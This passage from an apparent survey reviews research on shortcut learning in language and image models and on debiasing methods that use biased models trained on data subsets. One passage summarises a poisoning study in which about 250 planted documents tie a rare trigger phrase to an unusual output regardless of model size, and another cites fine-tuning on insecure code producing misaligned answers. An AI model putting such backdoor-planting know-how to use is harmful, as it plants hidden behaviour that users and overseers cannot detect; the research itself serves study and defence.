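In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT with about 355 million parameters, on 16 to 512 MNLI pairs per label, with five random samples at each size. They placed a blank between the two sentences of each pair and compared the model's probabilities for "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" as the missing word, so the model could classify pairs before any fine-tuning.

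| RoBERTa-large | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 51.1% | 62.6% |
| 512 pairs per label | 84.3% | 54.8% |
| 512 pairs per label, with a penalty for changing pretrained weights | 82.7% | 60.2% |

The HANS averages understate the change. On the part of HANS that tests reordered words, accuracy fell below 10% on conflicting pairs and reached 100% on aligned pairs as the training set grew. This left a bias gap of more than 90 points after fine-tuning on 1,536 pairs, or 0.4% of MNLI. Like the earlier BERT experiments on 2,000 pairs, the result supports the view that a small subset is enough. At still smaller sizes, it supports the rival view, since the model relied less on overlap after fine-tuning on only a few dozen pairs.

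The share of overlapping pairs is about the same at every sample size, so the growing reliance must come from the larger number of examples or the additional training that comes with them. Based on McCoy and colleagues' counts, a random sample of 48 pairs usually contains none with complete overlap, while a sample of 1,536 contains about nine.

To separate examples from training steps, Utama and colleagues varied the number of epochs from 10 to 50 with 32 pairs per label, and from 1 to 9 with 512. Accuracy on conflicting pairs dropped immediately and then levelled off in both cases. They conclude that the number of examples probably matters more than the number of steps. With batches of 8, the smaller set was trained for about 120 to 600 updates and the larger for 192 to 1,728. Because these ranges overlap, the experiment partly separates the two effects, which other studies generally don't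 do. But it provides little evidence about the first hundred updates, when much of the change seems to have happened.

The model's starting point also matters. With a new output layer instead of the fill-in-the-blank format, the model guessed at the smallest training sizes and then went straight to labelling almost all overlapping pairs as entailed. With the fill-in-the-blank format, it started out fairly robust but lost that robustness during fine-tuning. Penalizing changes to the pretrained weights preserved some of it and lowered the MNLI score by only 1.6 points.

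### The number of carriers or their share

The "share" of a shortcut can mean its prevalence, which is the fraction of training examples that contain the cue, or its correlation strength, which is measured here only among those examples.

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, derive how much a shortcut should affect a model that has learned the training distribution exactly. If p(x) is the model's probability for label 1, f*(x) is the probability based on the target content alone, and s is the value of the shortcut, then

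$$\operatorname{logit} p(x) = \operatorname{logit} f^*(x) + \log\frac{P(s\mid y=1)}{P(s\mid y=0)}$$

where the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. With two equally common labels, the shortcut shifts the logit by 2.94 at a correlation strength of 95% and by 0.85 at 70%. The number of examples does not appear, because the model is assumed to know the distribution already.

A real learner has to estimate the shift from the carriers. Suppose a carriers agree with the cue, c contradict it, and the learner starts with no opinion. A standard estimate, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the probability that the next carrier will agree at (a + 1)/(a + c + 2):

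| Carriers that agree | Carriers that contradict | Estimated reliability of the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 91.7% |
| 100 | 0 | 99.0% |
| 95 | 5 | 94.1% |
| 950 | 50 | 94.9% |
| 9,500 | 500 | 95.0% |

If no example contradicts the cue, the learner's confidence keeps growing with the number of examples that contain it. If 5% of those examples contradict it, confidence is close to its limit after 100 of them, and the strength of the correlation matters much more than the number of examples. Examples without the cue don't affect the estimate. A neural network doesn't follow this rule exactly, but the rule helps explain why experiments on large models have different results.

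#### Evidence that number matters

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, provide the clearest test of whether learning depends on the number of examples or their share of the training data. They pretrained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included a few planted documents, which linked a rare phrase to an unusual output. 250 such documents had a similar effect on all the models, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much other text. The planted documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

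Model size and the amount of text grew together in that comparison, but fine-tuning experiments on a fixed model had the same result. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the number of planted examples remained the main factor even when the amount of other data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The pattern was similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

This fits the estimate above, because ordinary text without the phrase contains no evidence against the link. It also suggests that a small subset may not be enough for rare patterns, a question the experiments on image classifiers left open. A random tenth of the pretraining data would contain the phrase at the same rate but include only about 25 of the 250 documents. Since 100 documents were not enough in the full-data experiments, a model trained on that tenth would probably not learn the link. But a deliberately planted phrase differs from a natural shortcut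 such as word overlap, which some training examples contradict.

#### Evidence that share matters

*No Safe Dose* (2026) gives a useful contrast, although it concerns image generators rather than shortcuts. It compares generators trained on datasets of different sizes with different shares of unsafe images:

| Training images | Share unsafe | Number unsafe | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 1% | 80,000 | 20.6% |
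| 1 million | 1% | 10,000 | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 23.5% |
| 8 million | 10% | 800,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 10% | 100,000 | 26.2% |

Among datasets in which 1% of the images were unsafe, the number of unsafe images varied by a factor of 80, but the rate of unsafe outputs varied by only 2.9 percentage points. Two datasets had similar numbers of unsafe images (80,000 and 100,000), but their shares of unsafe images differed by a factor of ten, and their rates of unsafe outputs differed by 5.6 percentage points. The share of unsafe images mattered more than the number here, probably because no rare cue distinguishes them, so every safe image trains the generator away from unsafe outputs.

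Most fine-tuning studies can't distinguish the two explanations. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted a single token, such as a date, into 0% to 100% of the training texts from one class. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. When every training text in that class contained the token, the model assigned about 98% of 25,000 test texts, all containing the token, to that class. The effect was generally smaller when fewer training texts contained the token. But the dataset stayed the same size, so the number and the share of texts with the token fell together.

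*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) has the same limitation. It fine-tunes two vision-language models, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, and varies the share of training examples that contain misleading cues. Raising that share improved accuracy on new kinds of misleading cue but lowered it on ordinary images.

### Equal numbers, different shortcuts

A pretrained model may learn one shortcut and not another even when both have the same number of examples, prevalence and correlation strength. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model that could call a web search or a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, which benefit from search, and 500 mathematics questions, which benefit from Python. Each run added a cue to all 500 questions of one kind.

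When the cue on the factual questions looked like a reference to a web index, the model learned to search when it saw the cue. Adding the cue to school mathematics problems raised the rate of unnecessary searches from 0.9% to 40.1%. Adding code-like cues to the mathematics questions led to little extra use of Python on factual questions. This difference may have arisen because the model improved at the factual task during training but hardly at mathematics.

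The type of cue mattered too. Putting the code-like cues on the factual questions instead raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points. The model probably learned to associate web references with searching during pretraining, which would explain why 500 examples were enough to turn web references, but not code-like cues, into a strong shortcut.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, offer a theory of how pretraining can favour a shortcut. They consider an incidental attribute that all fine-tuning examples share, such as a malicious persona behind examples of insecure code. The pretrained model can already write code, so the task produces moderate gradients. The persona is unexpected, so it produces large ones, and they all point in the same direction. The mismatch between this direction and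 the main direction of the fine-tuning update is then at most

$$\frac{2m}{\alpha\sqrt r} + O\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\alpha\sqrt N}\right)$$

Here α is the average strength of the attribute's gradient, m is the strength of the average task gradient, r is the number of distinct directions in the task, τ is the variation between examples, and N is the number of examples. With a tenth of the examples, the second term is about 3.2 times as large. More examples therefore make the attribute stand out more from the noise without weakening it.

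The theorem assumes that the attribute produces the larger gradients, so it can't show that shortcuts generally do. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, however, blocking updates in the identified direction removed all misaligned answers to unrelated questions and kept 98% of the task performance. The study did not vary the number of examples.

### Whether larger models need more examples

Evidence on model size is mixed. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) found that larger models rely less on word overlap, as measured by the bias gap. In the few-shot experiments by Utama and colleagues, the larger RoBERTa also scored higher on HANS. But fine-tuning on 512 pairs per label lowered the score by a similar amount in both sizes, from 62.6% to 54.8% in the large model and from 58.1% to 49.9% in the smaller one.

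Mateos Salles and colleagues, by contrast, tested models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters and found that neither larger models nor longer fine-tuning solved the problem. The type of shortcut may explain the disagreement. Some MNLI pairs contradict the overlap shortcut, and a better model can learn from them. No training text contradicted the inserted token, so even a very capable model had no evidence against relying on it.

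Other experiments confirm that fairly large models still learn shortcuts, but they don't measure how much data this takes. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Llama 3 8B learned a false link between a topic and the sentiment of reviews, and lost accuracy when the link was reversed at test time. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) tested models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters and found that stronger correlations reduced factual recall and the models' ability to decline questions about unknown people.

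No published study appears to have varied the number of carriers and their share independently for a natural shortcut in a large language model. The experiments described here also used models much weaker than the strongest available in late 2026. The number of examples those stronger models need to learn a natural shortcut is therefore unknown, and it can't be inferred from results on BERT or ResNet-18.

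## Using subset-trained models to find and reduce shortcuts

If a model trained on a small subset relies mainly on shortcuts, most of the other training examples it gets wrong should be bias-conflicting. A second model can then give those examples more weight without anyone having to identify the shortcut in advance. Utama and colleagues built their debiasing method on this idea. The method is useful on some datasets, but its success is weaker evidence about what models learn from small subsets than it may seem.

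### From a subset to a weight for every example

Utama and colleagues first train a shallow model on a small random subset, whose size they choose by the model's accuracy and confidence on other examples. The shallow model then classifies the remaining training examples. It wasn't trained on them, so it can't have memorised the ones that conflict with a shortcut. An example probably agrees with a shortcut if the model gives the correct label a high probability, and probably conflicts with one if the model gives a wrong label a high probability. The researchers then train the main model, a new copy of the same pretrained network, with a loss that takes these probabilities into account.

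Let c be the correct label, and let p_b and p_d be the probabilities from the shallow model and the main model. Example reweighting multiplies the usual loss by the shallow model's doubt about the correct label:

$$L_{\text{reweighting}} = -(1-p_b^{c})\,\log p_d^{c}$$

Product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label k, rescales them to sum to one, and applies the usual loss to the result:

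$$L_{\text{product}} = -\log\frac{p_d^{c}\,p_b^{c}}{\sum_k p_d^{k}\,p_b^{k}}$$

Training updates only the main model, which makes the final predictions alone. When the shallow model gives the right answer, the product is nearly right too, so the main model learns little from that example.

Suppose the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor". The premise "The doctor paid the actor yesterday" entails it, while the correct label for the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" is neutral. A shallow model that uses word overlap might give both pairs a probability of 0.9 for entailment and 0.05 for each of the other two labels. The reweighting factors are then 0.10 for the aligned pair and 0.95 for the conflicting one. If 95 of every 100 pairs were aligned and five were conflicting, reweighting would raise the conflicting pairs' share of the total weight from 5% to 33%.

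The two losses act differently as training goes on. The table shows how strongly each pair pushes up the main model's raw score for the correct label.

| Loss and state of the main model | Aligned pair | Conflicting pair |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, undecided between labels | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Product of experts, undecided | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Reweighting, gives the correct label 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
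| Product of experts, gives the correct label 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.70 |

Reweighting always counts the conflicting pair 9.5 times as much as the other pair when the main model is equally confident on both. With product of experts, the ratio starts at 9.5 but rises to about 51 in the last row, because the main model has to outweigh the shallow model's strong prediction of entailment.

Utama and colleagues also tried confidence regularisation, which uses a teacher model trained in the standard way on the full dataset. The method makes the teacher's probabilities less confident for examples that the shallow model predicts well, then trains the main model to reproduce the adjusted probabilities. It keeps every example in the training set.

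Reweighting and product of experts, by contrast, discard a lot of information. Given the accuracy and confidence required of the shallow model for MNLI, more than half of the training set may get weights below 0.1. To recover some of the lost information, Utama and colleagues use annealing, which gradually softens the shallow model's probabilities during training. They raise each probability to a power that falls from 1 to 0.8, then rescale. In the example, the aligned pair's weight would rise from 0.10 to about 0.17 by the end of training.

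### Gains and costs on text

Standard BERT scored 61.5% on HANS, a test in which word overlap is misleading half the time. All three methods raised this score considerably. The table compares versions of the methods that use shallow models with earlier versions that used hand-built features for a known shortcut, in this case word overlap.

| Method | Known shortcut | Shallow model | Shallow model with annealing |
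|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 69.2% | 68.6% | 69.7% |
| Product of experts | 67.9% | 68.5% | 66.8% |
| Confidence regularisation | 69.1% | 67.7% | 67.1% |

The best result, 69.7%, came from a shallow model that received no information about word overlap. Its half-point lead over the known-shortcut version is too small to be meaningful, since HANS scores vary a lot between training runs and the known-shortcut results come from other papers. But the shallow model evidently provided most of the benefit of the hand-built features.

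Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs fell from 84.5% to 81.4% with reweighting and to 80.7% with product of experts, both without annealing. Annealing recovered 1.2 points for product of experts but lowered its HANS score by 1.7 points. Confidence regularisation reduced accuracy least, to 83.9%.

The trade-off was harsher for duplicate questions. The test set PAWS contains question pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. Reweighting without annealing raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for non-duplicates in PAWS from 17.6 to 69.9, but lowered it for duplicates in the ordinary QQP data from 87.9 to 75.7. Some of the gain on PAWS may therefore come from the model labeling more pairs as non-duplicates, rather than from judging their meaning better.

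When Utama and colleagues annealed the shallow model's probabilities to uniform by the end of training on QQP, the aligned examples regained their full weight and performance on PAWS fell back to that of standard training. The main model readily returned to the shortcut despite the debiasing earlier in training.

More encouragingly, the gains were not confined to one shortcut. Among MNLI models trained with confidence regularisation, the shallow-model version beat standard BERT on all four of the other sentence-pair collections tested, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. The version aimed at word overlap did worse than standard BERT on two of them. The differences are small, but they fit the earlier finding that shallow models pick up more than one surface pattern.

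### Echoes trains on all the data

Echoes, the debiasing method of Hu and colleagues, trains its biased model on all the images and gradually gives less weight to the ones the model gets wrong. Their experiment with small subsets of CelebA and UrbanCars only motivated the idea that a biased model can do without some of the data.

Every image starts with a weight of 1. After each epoch, the method halves the weight of each misclassified image:

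$$w \leftarrow \tfrac12\,w \quad\text{if the biased model misclassifies the image}$$

It does this only for classes whose error rate is below a threshold (30% for UrbanCars and 50% for CelebA), because a model that still does badly on a whole class has not yet learned the shortcut for it. The target model trains at the same time with the inverse weights, rescaled so that every class has the same total. If the biased model has misclassified an image five times, that image has a weight of 1/32 in the biased model's training and, before rescaling, 32 in the target model's.

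This method addresses memorisation differently from training on a subset. The biased model is trained on the conflicting images, but they soon carry too little weight for it to memorise them. Its error on them stayed high throughout training.

| Task | Training | Worst group | Average over groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smiling | Standard | 36.0% | 76.0% |
| CelebA, smiling | Echoes | 58.7% | 69.5% |
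| CelebA, narrow eyes | Standard | 13.1% | 60.6% |
| CelebA, narrow eyes | Echoes | 48.3% | 62.1% |
| CelebA, arched eyebrows | Standard | 9.6% | 61.9% |
| CelebA, arched eyebrows | Echoes | 35.5% | 58.0% |
| UrbanCars | Standard | 19.2% | 60.6% |
| UrbanCars | Echoes | 48.5% | 63.2% |

Worst-group accuracy rose by a large amount, but on three of the four tasks it is still below the 50% expected from guessing. On the smiling task, average accuracy fell by 6.5 points. The gender gap on that task shrank from 41.0 points to 7.3, partly because accuracy fell on groups that had benefited from the shortcut.

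Results on UrbanCars also show that a method can reduce reliance on one shortcut much more than on another. Echoes reduced the background gap from 48.9 points to 4.8 but the object gap only from 23.7 to 15.7. BPA, an earlier method in the same comparison, reduced the background gap to 32.3 and increased the object gap to 29.7. Using a model trained on a small subset might make this imbalance worse. In the experiments by Dharmasiri and colleagues, 400 images were enough to learn the background but not to learn the object equally well. Such a model's errors would mostly be on images with unusual backgrounds, so the main model could still rely on the object.

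### What a biased model's errors contain

The method works as long as examples that conflict with the shortcuts are more common among the biased models' errors than in the dataset. These gains therefore don't show that the biased models had learned only shortcuts.

The biased model in Echoes, for example, still classified 45.3% of conflicting UrbanCars test images correctly. If it made errors at the same rates on the 8,000 training images, it would misclassify about 585 of the 7,220 aligned images and 427 of the 780 conflicting ones. Conflicting images would then make up 42% of its errors, compared with just under 10% of the training set. The real share would be somewhat lower, because images on which both shortcuts conflict are much more common in the test set. Giving more weight to all the misclassified images would still make the shortcuts less predictive, even though most of those images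 would be aligned.

On MNLI, the flagged examples are even more mixed. Shallow models with 61% to 65% accuracy would misclassify roughly 145,000 of the remaining training pairs. Only 261 pairs in the whole training set have complete word overlap and contradict the overlap shortcut. Many of the other misclassified pairs conflict with partial overlap or with cues such as negation, but a large number are probably difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Echoes has a similar problem, and its published formula puts no upper limit on the weights. A mislabelled photograph that the biased model gets wrong 20 times would count about a million times as much as one it always gets right, before the classes are rescaled.

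Errors also occur in the other direction, because a main model doesn't necessarily use the shortcut on examples that are easy for a biased model. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested this on MNLI and FEVER. They compared a standard BERT model with two biased models, one given only part of each input and one with a much smaller network. For every example that BERT and a biased model both got right, they removed one word at a time and measured how much the score for the correct label changed. If the two models depended on different words, they counted the example as handled differently. Two people checked 1,000 cases by hand, and their judgements agreed closely with this measure.

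On MNLI, BERT handled 32% of the easy examples differently from each biased model. On FEVER, the share was about a third for the model with partial inputs and close to half for the small network. In one example labeled as a contradiction, the biased model relied mainly on "never", while BERT also used "worked" in the premise and the whole phrase "never worked". Reducing the weight of such examples wastes useful training data, which may explain part of the drop in performance on ordinary test sets. Amirkhani and Pilehvar caution that a model using different words may still be using a shortcut, only a different one. They did not test models trained on small subsets, which might behave more like BERT because they share its size and pretraining.

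But the quality of the biased model matters. Nam and colleagues weight each example by the biased model's share of the two models' combined loss. On coloured digits, where 1% of examples conflicted with the shortcut, this raised accuracy on balanced test data from 50.3% to 74.0% when they trained the biased model with generalised cross-entropy. With the standard loss, accuracy was 49.9%, no better than without debiasing. The biased model trained with the standard loss had learned part of the task, so its errors separated the conflicting examples from the rest less clearly.

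Other parts of a debiasing method can also produce much of the gain. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses the same 1 − p as reweighting but turns it into the probability of sampling each example. The paper tests this method on BFFHQ, a set of face photographs with age as the label and gender as the shortcut. In the training set, 0.5% of the images conflict with the shortcut.

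| Training on BFFHQ | Accuracy on conflicting images |
|---|---|
| Standard | 55.9% |
| Resampling, biased model trained with standard loss | 54.6% |
| As above, with the main model starting from the biased model | 57.5% |
| As above, with generalised cross-entropy for the biased model | 63.4% |
| As above, with random changes to the images | 76.8% |

Resampling alone did not help. Random crops, rotations and colour changes improved the score most, by adding variety to the few images that conflict with the shortcut. The final score is therefore weak evidence of how purely the biased model learned the shortcut, although Han and colleagues list that model's quality as a limitation of their method.

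### Choosing the subset instead of drawing it at random

*Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) found that examples that conflict with the shortcut act as noise when a biased model is learning it, and that removing them from the biased model's training set improved the debiased model. Random sampling leaves the share of these examples about the same, so a subset selected to be more biased should work better for training the biased model than a random one of the same size.

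In June 2026, Fazla and Hashemi put a selected subset to the opposite use, as the training set for the final model. They train the biased model on all the data. After each epoch, they give an image a weight of

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\text{loss}}{\text{median loss}}\right)$$

so an image with the median loss has a weight of 0.37 and one with five times that loss has 0.007. The biased model concentrates on what it already finds easy. They then freeze it and train their second network with what is essentially the product-of-experts loss.

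Each image has two difficulty scores: its average loss over training in each of the two networks. To build a subset, the method groups the images by how the biased network's loss changes over training. It first takes the group with high losses, which probably conflict with the shortcut. It fills the remaining places with images from the other group, spread evenly from easy to hard by the second network's scores. The final model gets standard training on this subset. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

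| Dataset | Full dataset | Random 10% | Group-balanced 10% | Selected 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 62.2% | 92.7% | 91.9% |
| Coloured digits | 56.6% | 1.8% | 71.7% | 83.4% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 66.0% | 70.1% | 79.4% |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0% | 51.1% | 84.0% | 84.3% |

The Waterbirds gain is 10.8 points by these figures, slightly less than the 11.33% reported elsewhere in the paper. Selection beat standard training on the full dataset in all four cases. Only the group-balanced subsets required shortcut labels, and they did about as well as the selected subsets on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars-B, a version of UrbanCars. On those datasets, most of the gain probably comes from finding enough conflicting images, with little added by the task-difficulty score. On the coloured digits, the selected subset scored 11.7 points higher than the balanced subsets, but the balanced subsets'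 scores varied by almost 14 points between runs. MetaShift provides the clearest evidence that selection offers more than balance.

The random subsets did worse than the full dataset every time, which agrees with the results of Dharmasiri and colleagues. The method needs two networks trained on all the data before it can choose a tenth of it, so it saves compute only when researchers reuse the subset.

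### When debiasing is worse than doing nothing

Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, reported in October that most of the debiasing methods they tried on UrbanCars did worse than no debiasing. Unlike the methods above, all the methods they tried leave CLIP, a pretrained image network, unchanged and edit the features it produces. Three use a language model to guess the shortcut from the class names, then remove the corresponding direction from the features.

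A linear classifier trained on the unedited features had a worst-group accuracy of 38.71%. This fell to 3.23% with features edited by PRISM, 8.06% with RoboShot and 11.29% with PRISM-mini. All these scores are multiples of 1/62, so the groups probably have only 62 test images each, which gives the scores a standard error of up to about six points, but the drops are still too large to be noise.

A wrong guess about the shortcuts explains only part of the failure. The language model had no basis for predicting an unrelated object beside each car. When Mertia and colleagues supplied correct descriptions of both shortcuts, PRISM improved to 17.74% and PRISM-mini to 20.97%, but both still scored below the unedited features. The background and object directions overlap in CLIP's features, with a cosine similarity of 0.58. The suggested explanation is that removing one direction leaves part of the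 other, and the classifier then relies more on what remains.

The result also depends on the type of classifier. When Mertia and colleagues classified images by their similarity to text descriptions instead of training a linear classifier, unedited CLIP scored 0% on its worst group, and two other debiasing methods reached 58.06% and 61.29%. The study therefore doesn't support a general conclusion about debiasing, or any conclusion about models trained on small subsets, which it did not test.

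Mertia and colleagues' own method is relevant to finding shortcuts without labels. Cars of different types have very similar CLIP features mainly when they share a background or an extra object. Among all pairs of training images from different classes, 18.1% share at least one shortcut, compared with 94.8% of the 986 most similar pairs. Mertia and colleagues trained a single linear transformation to move these similar pairs apart and bring dissimilar images of the same class together. Worst-group accuracy rose to 81.18%, and overall accuracy rose from 81.18% to 90.59%. The method needs a pretrained network whose features already encode both the shortcut and the task, but it doesn't need a biased model or the assumption that the shortcut is easier to learn than the task.

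### Shortcuts that are nearly as hard as the task

Methods that use a biased model need a point in training, or a subset size, at which the model has learned the shortcut but not the task. For a weak shortcut, there may be no such point or size. Nam and colleagues found that when the correlated attribute was harder to learn than the target, the losses on aligned and conflicting examples were almost indistinguishable. That case is harmless because the model did not rely on the attribute. The dangerous shortcuts are those of intermediate difficulty, which are hard enough to learn that these methods miss them but easy enough to damage the model.

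Qiu and colleagues tested this case on staircase functions, with 10 inputs for the shortcut and 14 for the task, and on their photographs of cats and dogs with a truck or car as the shortcut. They measured how well early-stopped models identified the conflicting examples with the Jaccard score:

$$J = \frac{\text{conflicting examples flagged}}{\text{examples that are flagged, conflicting or both}}$$

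If 6,000 examples conflict and a method flags 6,000, 4,000 of them correctly, the score is 4,000/8,000 = 0.5. On both datasets, the scores stayed below 0.5 throughout training. Qiu and colleagues then sampled the flagged examples more often, using flags from the stage of training at which they were most accurate, which a user without shortcut labels couldn't identify. Even with this advantage, worst-group accuracy was only 42% on the staircase data and 53% on the photographs, where guessing gives 50%.

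Accuracy on balanced data, converted here from the correlations in the paper, fell below that of standard training:

| Training | Staircase functions | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 69% |
| Four debiasing methods | 35–64% | 39–58% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced data | 81% | 78% |

The last row shows that the networks had learned features useful for the task. The debiasing methods failed because they emphasised the wrong examples. Qiu and colleagues did not train a biased model on a small subset, but such a model's errors would be no more informative if it learned parts of the shortcut and the task together.

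If a shortcut is rare and a small subset misses most of the examples that contain it, the biased model can't flag anything related to the shortcut. And if the main model learns the shortcut from the hardest of these examples, as Mulchandani and Kim found, giving hard examples more weight could strengthen it.

It is hard to tell when the method is being misapplied. A model trained on a small part of an unbiased dataset could also meet Utama and colleagues' conditions for a shallow model, but its confident errors would just be hard examples. *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias* (2023) reports this problem with another method that uses a biased model to identify conflicting examples. On unbiased training data, that method flagged hard examples as conflicting and emphasised them, and the final model did slightly worse than one with standard training.
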